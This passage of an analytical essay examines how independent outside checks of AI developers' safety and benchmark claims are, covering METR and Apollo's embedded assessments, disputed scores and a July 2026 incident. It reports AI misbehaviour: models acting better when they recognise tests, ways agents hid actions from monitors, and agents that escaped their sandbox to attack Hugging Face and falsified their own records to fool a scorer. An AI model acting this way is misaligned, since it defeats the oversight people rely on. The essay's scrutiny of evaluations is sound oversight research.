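A penalty deters only if someone is likely to discover the lie. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, notes that only the state's attorney general can bring a case. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from a US advocacy group, objects that the law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The attorney general may have to rely on employees who come forward. SB 53 protects them from retaliation, but the amendments removed that protection for contractors.

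## What makes an outside test independent

People discover a developer's false statements largely through tests by people outside the company. Readers are usually more confident when a model has passed both its developer's test and an outside laboratory's than when they know of only one result. The more easily the same problem could have affected both tests, the less the second result should add to their confidence.

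Two tests are independent to the extent that a fault in one doesn't change the other's chance of error. Independent tests can still agree all the time, as two good thermometers do because both follow the temperature. But if both thermometers hang on the same sunny wall, they will agree on a reading that is too high, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

For an unsafe system, an error is a pass. Tests A and B are then independent if

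$$P(B \text{ passes} \mid A \text{ passes, unsafe}) = P(B \text{ passes} \mid \text{unsafe})$$

and the same holds for failures among safe systems.

In the earlier example, 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones passed an outside test, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Suppose a second laboratory runs a test with the same rates, and the system passes that too. If the tests are independent, a safe system has a 0.81 chance of passing both and an unsafe one has a 0.04 chance, a ratio of about 20. If the tests share all their errors, the second always gives the same result as the first, so the ratio is still 4.5.

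Readers seldom know which case they are in. With an even chance of either, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.855}{0.12} \approx 7$$

This is much closer to 4.5 than to 20. Out of 100 unsafe systems, 12 would pass both tests, 10 of them because the tests shared errors. The table shows the effect on a reader who was 70% confident that the system was safe.

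| Chance that the tests share all their errors | Likelihood ratio of two passes | Remaining chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.3 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 14.6 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 7.1 | 5.7% |
| 100% | 4.5 | 8.7% |

Adding more laboratories helps less when their tests may share errors. If there is a 10% chance that all the tests share their errors, four passes have a ratio of about 32, compared with 410 for four independent passes. A fifth pass lowers the ratio slightly, to about 31. This is because even safe systems fail one test in ten, so a long unbroken run of passes is some evidence that the laboratories are all running in effect the same test.

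Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A laboratory that decided its results by coin toss would be independent of everyone, but its results would be worthless. METR had no stake in how well GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it still had to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated, and there is no obviously right answer. A tester can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success because the work passed, or leave it out. If a model honestly completes 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 30, its success rate is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% if they are left out.

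A poor independent test can therefore provide less evidence than a good test that shares some errors with the first. If 60% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones pass this independent test, a pass raises the ratio only from 4.5 to 5.4. The better test raised it to 7, despite a 50% chance that it shared every error with the first test.

### Whether varied evidence always counts for more

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that evidence from varied sources doesn't always support a claim better than the same amount from one source, though philosophers of science have long held that it does.

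Their counterexample requires sources that are probably unreliable. Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of being reliable. A reliable laboratory always gives the right verdict, while an unreliable one passes 20% of systems at random. The reader can have either two passes from one laboratory or one pass from each of two.

1. If one laboratory tests the system twice, a safe system passes both times with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.136. An unsafe one does so with probability 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036. The ratio is 3.8.
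2. If two laboratories test it once each, a safe system passes each test with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and an unsafe one with probability 0.18. The ratio for both passes is (0.28 / 0.18)² = 2.4.

One laboratory is better here because a worthless laboratory would rarely pass the same system twice. The repeated pass is therefore evidence that the laboratory is reliable. In general, with *ρ* for the chance that a laboratory is reliable and *a* for the chance that a worthless one gives a pass, the single laboratory wins exactly when

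$$(1 - \rho)(1 - a) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The counterexample works only if both factors exceed a half, which means that a worthless laboratory must fail most of the systems it tests. It doesn't work for a test that passes nearly everything, which is what people who distrust AI safety tests usually fear.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), François Claveau made the related objection that Bovens and Hartmann treat an unreliable source as one that answers at random each time, whereas many bad instruments err in the same direction every time. Repeating a measurement with such an instrument adds no evidence, so varied sources again give stronger support. But Claveau also found that when sources are only partly independent, making them slightly more independent can sometimes weaken the support they provide. Claveau and Olivier Grenier later concluded that the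 variety-of-evidence thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions.

The most important faults in AI testing are generally the kind Claveau described, because they remain when someone repeats the test.

### Broken tasks and borrowed data

SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks that companies use to compare their coding models. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. An outside laboratory that reruns the benchmark can catch a developer that misreported its score, but it will run the same broken tasks. If every broken task rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, and every laboratory would get the same result. OpenAI has an interest in how people see a benchmark that its competitors also use, but this matters less than usual because outsiders can inspect the tasks.

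Outside assessors can also share a developer's error when they rely on the developer to supply the model. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. Finding a fault in an early checkpoint helps the developer, which can still fix it. But a clean result from an early checkpoint applies to the released product only if the two versions behave alike, and the developer knows far more about that than the assessor does.

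Most evaluations of leading models involve some cooperation of this kind. A list on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* page marks twelve of its fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026 as partnerships. The three without company involvement all tested Chinese models that anyone can download, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

An outside reviewer's dependence on a company is harder to see when the reviewer has access to the company's records. From August to October 2026, METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic to see whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark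 index Anthropic itself uses, the figure was 1.9. The company's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to its use of data from unreleased models.

The agreement between 1.7 and 1.9 confirms little, because a flaw in Anthropic's index could affect both figures. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR's own judgement was more useful in assessing informal polls on the company's messaging system, where employees had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. It treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had given them with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the whole company's.

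### Models that recognise a test

Some errors come from the model itself. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better as a result, the developer and the outside laboratory may both get a misleading result, however careful they are.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into this problem in 2025 while trying to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to do what its developer wants while secretly pursuing something else. They taught models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting, and counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini,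 a smaller model.

Those are large reductions, across more than 180 test environments. But the models often speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test, and the training made such remarks more explicit. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed the model's awareness of the test from its reasoning, and rarer when they added it. So the training may partly have taught the models to behave well when they suspected a test. OpenAI acknowledged that this might confound the results. Apollo's involvement could not prevent that, because both organisations were measuring the behaviour of the same models.

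If one unsafe model in ten recognises both of the independent tests described earlier and behaves perfectly in them, the chance that an unsafe model passes both rises from 4% to 13.6%, and the likelihood ratio of two passes falls from about 20 to about 6. Adding a third test that these models also recognise would not catch them.

A model can also become more likely to recognize tests while its developer is training it for something else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant to improve its abilities. These figures exclude any cases where the model recognized a test but didn't mention it in writing.

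Testers can try to make their tests more realistic or look at how models behave during ordinary work. They can also compare checkpoints from different stages of training, because a model may stop showing a fault that was visible earlier. An outsider with access only to the finished product can't compare checkpoints and has little chance of seeing how the model behaves during ordinary work.

Several tests might also share blind spots other than awareness. Charnock and colleagues mention Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model inclined to seek high scores from whatever graded it. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Repeating those tests elsewhere would probably have given the same reassuring result.

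### Who pays, and who may publish

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious incentive to please a company, but it still needs the company's cooperation to test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, a concern experts raised in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. Other ties are less clear-cut than equity. In November 2026, OpenAI's chosen assessors included Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might reasonably expect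 another offer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute AVERI, proposes standard contract terms and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes waiting periods before people move between auditing a company and working in the industry. US banking has a similar rule, under which certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

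A developer's control over publication can weaken a test as evidence as much as its funding can. If the developer commissions only one test, a published pass keeps its likelihood ratio of 4.5 even if the developer could have blocked a failure, because unsafe systems still pass only 20% of the time. But if the developer hires five laboratories and allows only passes to be published, the ratio for a published pass falls to about 1.5, as it did for five runs of one test.

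Redactions are a subtler problem, because reviewers may not be free to disclose them. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The reviewers had no independent right to disclose that anything had been redacted. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

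METR had better terms for its study of the pace of research at Anthropic, because it had the right to disclose redactions and to say which conclusions depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

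That argument is reasonable, though it also suits a company with competitors. Either way, the public has to take METR's conclusion on trust, because the redacted page would look the same if METR had misread the evidence. Because of the notice, readers at least know they haven't seen the whole case.

The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

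### Assessors inside the company

Many of the limits above come from testing at a distance. An embedded assessment is meant to reduce them by giving outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left the calls of subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored. Some simple tricks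 for fooling the monitor worked very well.

An outsider who tested a Claude model through a normal account could not have found these faults, which were in Anthropic's infrastructure. The company could also have sincerely stated beforehand that it monitored its agents. But the exercise was small and covered only some of the monitoring, and METR doesn't mention any assessment of whether staff acted on the alarms. Monitoring systems also change constantly, so a clean result could soon be out of date.

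Embedding assessors in a company makes a test more accurate but somewhat less independent. The assessor uses the company's computers, needs its permission to see material and relies on its staff to explain it. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had escorts and used devices that never left the building. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they also give the company many chances to influence what an assessor sees.

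Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels based largely on how much an auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, which they regarded in January 2026 as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. The second level adds more access to private information and a wider view of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company itself. They recommended the first level for leading AI systems in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and considered the third and fourth not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in more auditing. But admitting that auditors cannot yet rule out deception does little to promote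 their services.

Six METR employees now have laptops and desks at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October 2026. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

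OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date (training in which a model gets rewards for success) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo has the most explicit plan. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI and which amount to this:

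1. Nothing in the training gave models a reason to subvert these controls.
2. Models don't try it even in demanding tests designed to provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while working inside OpenAI.
4. If a model were reasoning about how to do it, that reasoning could be detected.

Stating the claims first makes it easier for an assessment to count against them. For example, one clear transcript of a model disabling its monitoring during internal work would refute the third claim, so Titelbaum's complaint about no-lose investigations would not apply to a search for such transcripts.

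A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence for some of the claims than for others. The second claim could look true only because the model recognised the tests. If the fourth is false, an assessor might read thousands of transcripts of internal use, find no trace of subversion and wrongly conclude that the third is true. The four results will therefore not be independent, and a reader should look at the fourth before giving much weight to the third.

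UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI cannot withhold data just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

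Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the access given to assessors falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the US radio network NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

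The critics are right that the programme falls short of what was promised. A real employee hears about problems by accident, in a corridor or a message thread, but an assessor who must name the relevant people beforehand will mostly learn about problems that someone already suspected. Even this narrower access is much more than a laboratory gets when it tests a model over the internet.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

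Employees can help assessors only if they feel free to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual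 property. He denied leaking any.

OpenAI gave a quite different account in a statement of 9 October, reproduced in The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described, and denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings. OpenAI didn't give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

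The three had addressed some suspicions in an open letter. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they were not the source of a press leak about OpenAI's newer model designs. They also said they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

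Outsiders can't settle this from the statements. OpenAI could have written the same thing whether it had dismissed people for a real breach or wanted to discourage contact with evaluators. Outsiders must also take the former employees' accounts on trust, and those employees have their own reputations to protect. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. A reply would help them judge the accusation but wouldn't necessarily inform anyone else.

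The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. If employees believe that talking to METR could get them fired, they will keep quiet about problems that management has missed or would prefer not to discuss. An assessor will then tend to miss the same problems as the company, which is the kind of shared error that embedding was supposed to reduce. The researchers wrote in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI has an obvious interest in denying that, but it could reduce the fear by stating clearly what staff may tell assessors.

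One of Korbak and Balesni's worries was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. The company included METR in the November programme, in line with its statement that it would continue to work with outside assessors. Korbak was still not satisfied, and wrote after the announcement that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" which OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. For Apollo's assessment, employees who are not on the approved list may approach the assessors, but the assessors must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is unlikely to reassure a nervous employee.

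### What Illinois and the European Union require

The November programme and Anthropic's arrangements with METR are voluntary. Both companies link them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Some rules now go further, and Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant parts of two of them.

Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer could meet that duty by describing a modest use of outsiders. The law also requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to independently audit its compliance with these requirements. Such an audit could reveal that a company had ignored its framework, but it might not reveal that the framework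 was too weak or that the safety tests described in it were bad.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" evaluate their models. This brings in a second group of testers, which an audit of paperwork might not. But an evaluator could meet this requirement while running the same public benchmark as the developer, on a version of the model that the developer supplied, and the model could still recognise the test.

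## What outside checks of developers' claims have found

When outsiders rerun a developer's tests on a public model, they often get much the same score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Epoch used the best-performing model it had already tested from each of eight developers.

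| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
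| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. (Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed.)

However, the comparison could only have detected fairly large exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors ran from 2 to 3.2 points, so a reported score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points to count as significantly different. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If honest scores were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of seven would fall above about one time in 16. This weakly suggests that companies choose settings that slightly raise their models' scores, but a one-point difference would rarely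 change anyone's decision.

Companies have more reason than usual to report GPQA scores honestly, because outsiders can easily rerun the test. A company that invented a score would probably be caught within days, and would have gained only a few points on one test among dozens. Epoch warns that its results may not carry over to other benchmarks. Agreement between Epoch's scores and the companies' scores shows only that the companies reported theirs accurately. If the questions had leaked into the models' training data, both sets of scores would be too high.

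A company's accuracy in reporting one test score is a poor guide to its accuracy in reporting others. Meta's reported GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick matched the outside result to within the noise. But in April 2025, according to BusinessGhana, Meta admitted to promoting benchmark scores from a different version of a model than the one it gave developers.

### o3 and the unpublished maths problems

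A bigger gap appeared that month on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch had created. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch tested the released model and measured a score of about 10%, which it published on 18 April 2025 (date from Crouse (2025), *OpenAI’s o3*).

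Those scores are now out of date, since OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of a revised version of the benchmark. But the episode shows how many things can differ between two tests that seem the same.

OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, relays OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released model for speed. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested a pre-release o3 on its own puzzles, also reported that the public model was different.

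The amount of computing power had probably changed too. According to BusinessGhana, Mark Chen of OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had an unusually large amount of computing power for each problem. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful harness.

Finally, the problems had changed. OpenAI's figure may have come from an earlier set of 180, and Epoch used a later set of 290. This change can't explain the whole drop if the later set included the earlier problems. A model that scored 25% on 180 problems solved 45 of them. If it could still solve those 45, it would score 15.5% on the larger set even if it failed every new problem.

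The innocent explanation is that OpenAI accurately reported what its best system could do in December, mentioned that the settings were unusual, and then sold a cheaper system. The less innocent one is that OpenAI let customers associate the name "o3" with a score that the version they could buy didn't reach. Both fit the facts. Whatever its motives, OpenAI would have prevented the confusion by publishing a new score for the released model next to the old one.

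Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI funded the benchmark and commissioned its 300 core problems. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch to keep the funding secret until the day OpenAI unveiled o3, and an Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not been told about it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch held back a separate set to test models independently.

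Readers who saw the result in December didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen many of the answers, so the test looked independent. I know of no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The 10% score is mild evidence that it didn't, because a model trained on the solutions should have scored higher. Epoch also published a result that embarrassed its funder, which counts in its favour.

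### How Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's current benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of simple-looking puzzle games. Players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and humans can solve every game. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

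The two harnesses differ mainly in what information Astra retains from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises the history when it gets long.

Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

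OpenAI had argued for these settings about five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers say they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. They found that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so it can fairly claim that the higher score is closer to what customers get.

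ARC Prize says its own harness makes scores comparable because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. I don't think either side is wrong. The 99.9% score measures what Astra can do with its maker's tools, while the 62.7% score is more useful for comparing it with other models. ARC Prize ran both tests, so neither number depends on OpenAI's word alone.

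OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the result less carefully than it was tested. It states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that its score is so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. That is true with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness the model still misses more than a third of the points.

The post also has a table that lists Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. The Sol and Claude Opus 5 scores came from the Standard harness. A footnote explains that OpenAI changed two settings for Astra, but readers have to infer that the other models ran without those changes.

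TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. It acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the unfair comparison. It also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia. The gap between 99.9% and 30.2% is therefore very weak evidence about whether Astra is a better model than Opus 5.

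Readers may also take "saturates" to mean that the problem behind the benchmark has been solved. ARC Prize explicitly declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life.

### Numbers that moved after the launch

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* in Fortune, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that some of its other figures changed after publication. According to TNW's summary of her report, Astra's score on an internal test of hallucination (stating false things as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later back to 4.2%, and the FrontierMath score listed for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%.

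OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the harness and the run. An executive at Snorkel AI, which works on training data and evaluation, said that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch. Two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up, so not every change favoured Astra. But one competitor's score changed by almost ten points, more than the few OpenAI described, and readers of the page had no way to see that it had changed.

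An outsider with access to FrontierMath could settle the argument over Fable 5.1 by running the test, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the hallucination score that way. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for the method in Astra's system card and found that the card didn't even give the number of questions. If the figure had stayed at 2% instead of changing to 4.2%, readers would have had no grounds for objecting.

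Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of many companies' models, gave OpenAI's Astra 61.2 on its Intelligence Index, barely above Sol's 60.9 and behind Fable 5.1's 65.7. These scores don't support OpenAI's broader claim that Astra is "the world's most intelligent" model. OpenAI deserves some credit for printing the scores in its own post.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about the firm's index for coding agents. It calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but its table gives only Astra's score on this index, 67.0, and leaves the space for Fable 5.1 blank. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads the index with 70. Anthropic had announced Fable 5.1 only two days before Astra's launch, so the score may not have been ready, although OpenAI did have the model's score on the Intelligence Index.

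### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

The checks described so far required only a model and a test. Outsiders needed much more to check OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and the agents were supposed to have no internet access.

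Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It could tell from its records that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI admitted on 21 July that one of its models was responsible, which Hugging Face might never have learned otherwise.

Two longer accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

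OpenAI could examine its training runs, security logs and staff messages, and outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike helped it. The three investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, and they focused on the week from 7 to 13 July.

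| Finding | OpenAI's summary | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents meant to work alone shared an unauthorised message board | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased research model did most of it | Yes | Yes, about 95% of the agents |
| Impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating | Yes | Yes |
| Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Agents falsified parts of their own records | Not mentioned | Yes, in about 7% of transcripts |
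| Staff saw warning signs in late May | Yes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Current monitoring would have raised the alarm in time | Yes | Outside the agreed scope |

The agreement in the first three rows is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. OpenAI gave the outsiders their data, could redact any non-public information from their post, and used their findings in its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

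To check whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back a large group of transcripts, many of the sampled messages would have had no matching transcript. They also stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

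Wijk and colleagues were originally going to spend two days on site. OpenAI found the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited them back twice and, for the last visit, supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They say they substantially expanded and revised their report each time.

The most troubling finding that appears only in the outsiders' account is that agents falsified records. In at least 96 transcripts, the record shows an agent running a different command from the one it actually ran, or shows a false result. All the cases the outsiders found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice, and it could have misled both OpenAI and the outsiders, since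 both relied on such transcripts.

The accounts also differ in emphasis about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because many already had an answer and believed that the scorer would reject it. OpenAI also describes this mistaken belief, so the disagreement is small. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier statement that there was no malicious intent, although Hugging Face could only see what the agents did on its servers.

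Two of OpenAI's claims fell outside the investigators' scope, and they deserve different amounts of trust. One is that a team inside the company saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this its main point. Readers can believe this claim without an outside check because it is an admission against OpenAI's own interest.

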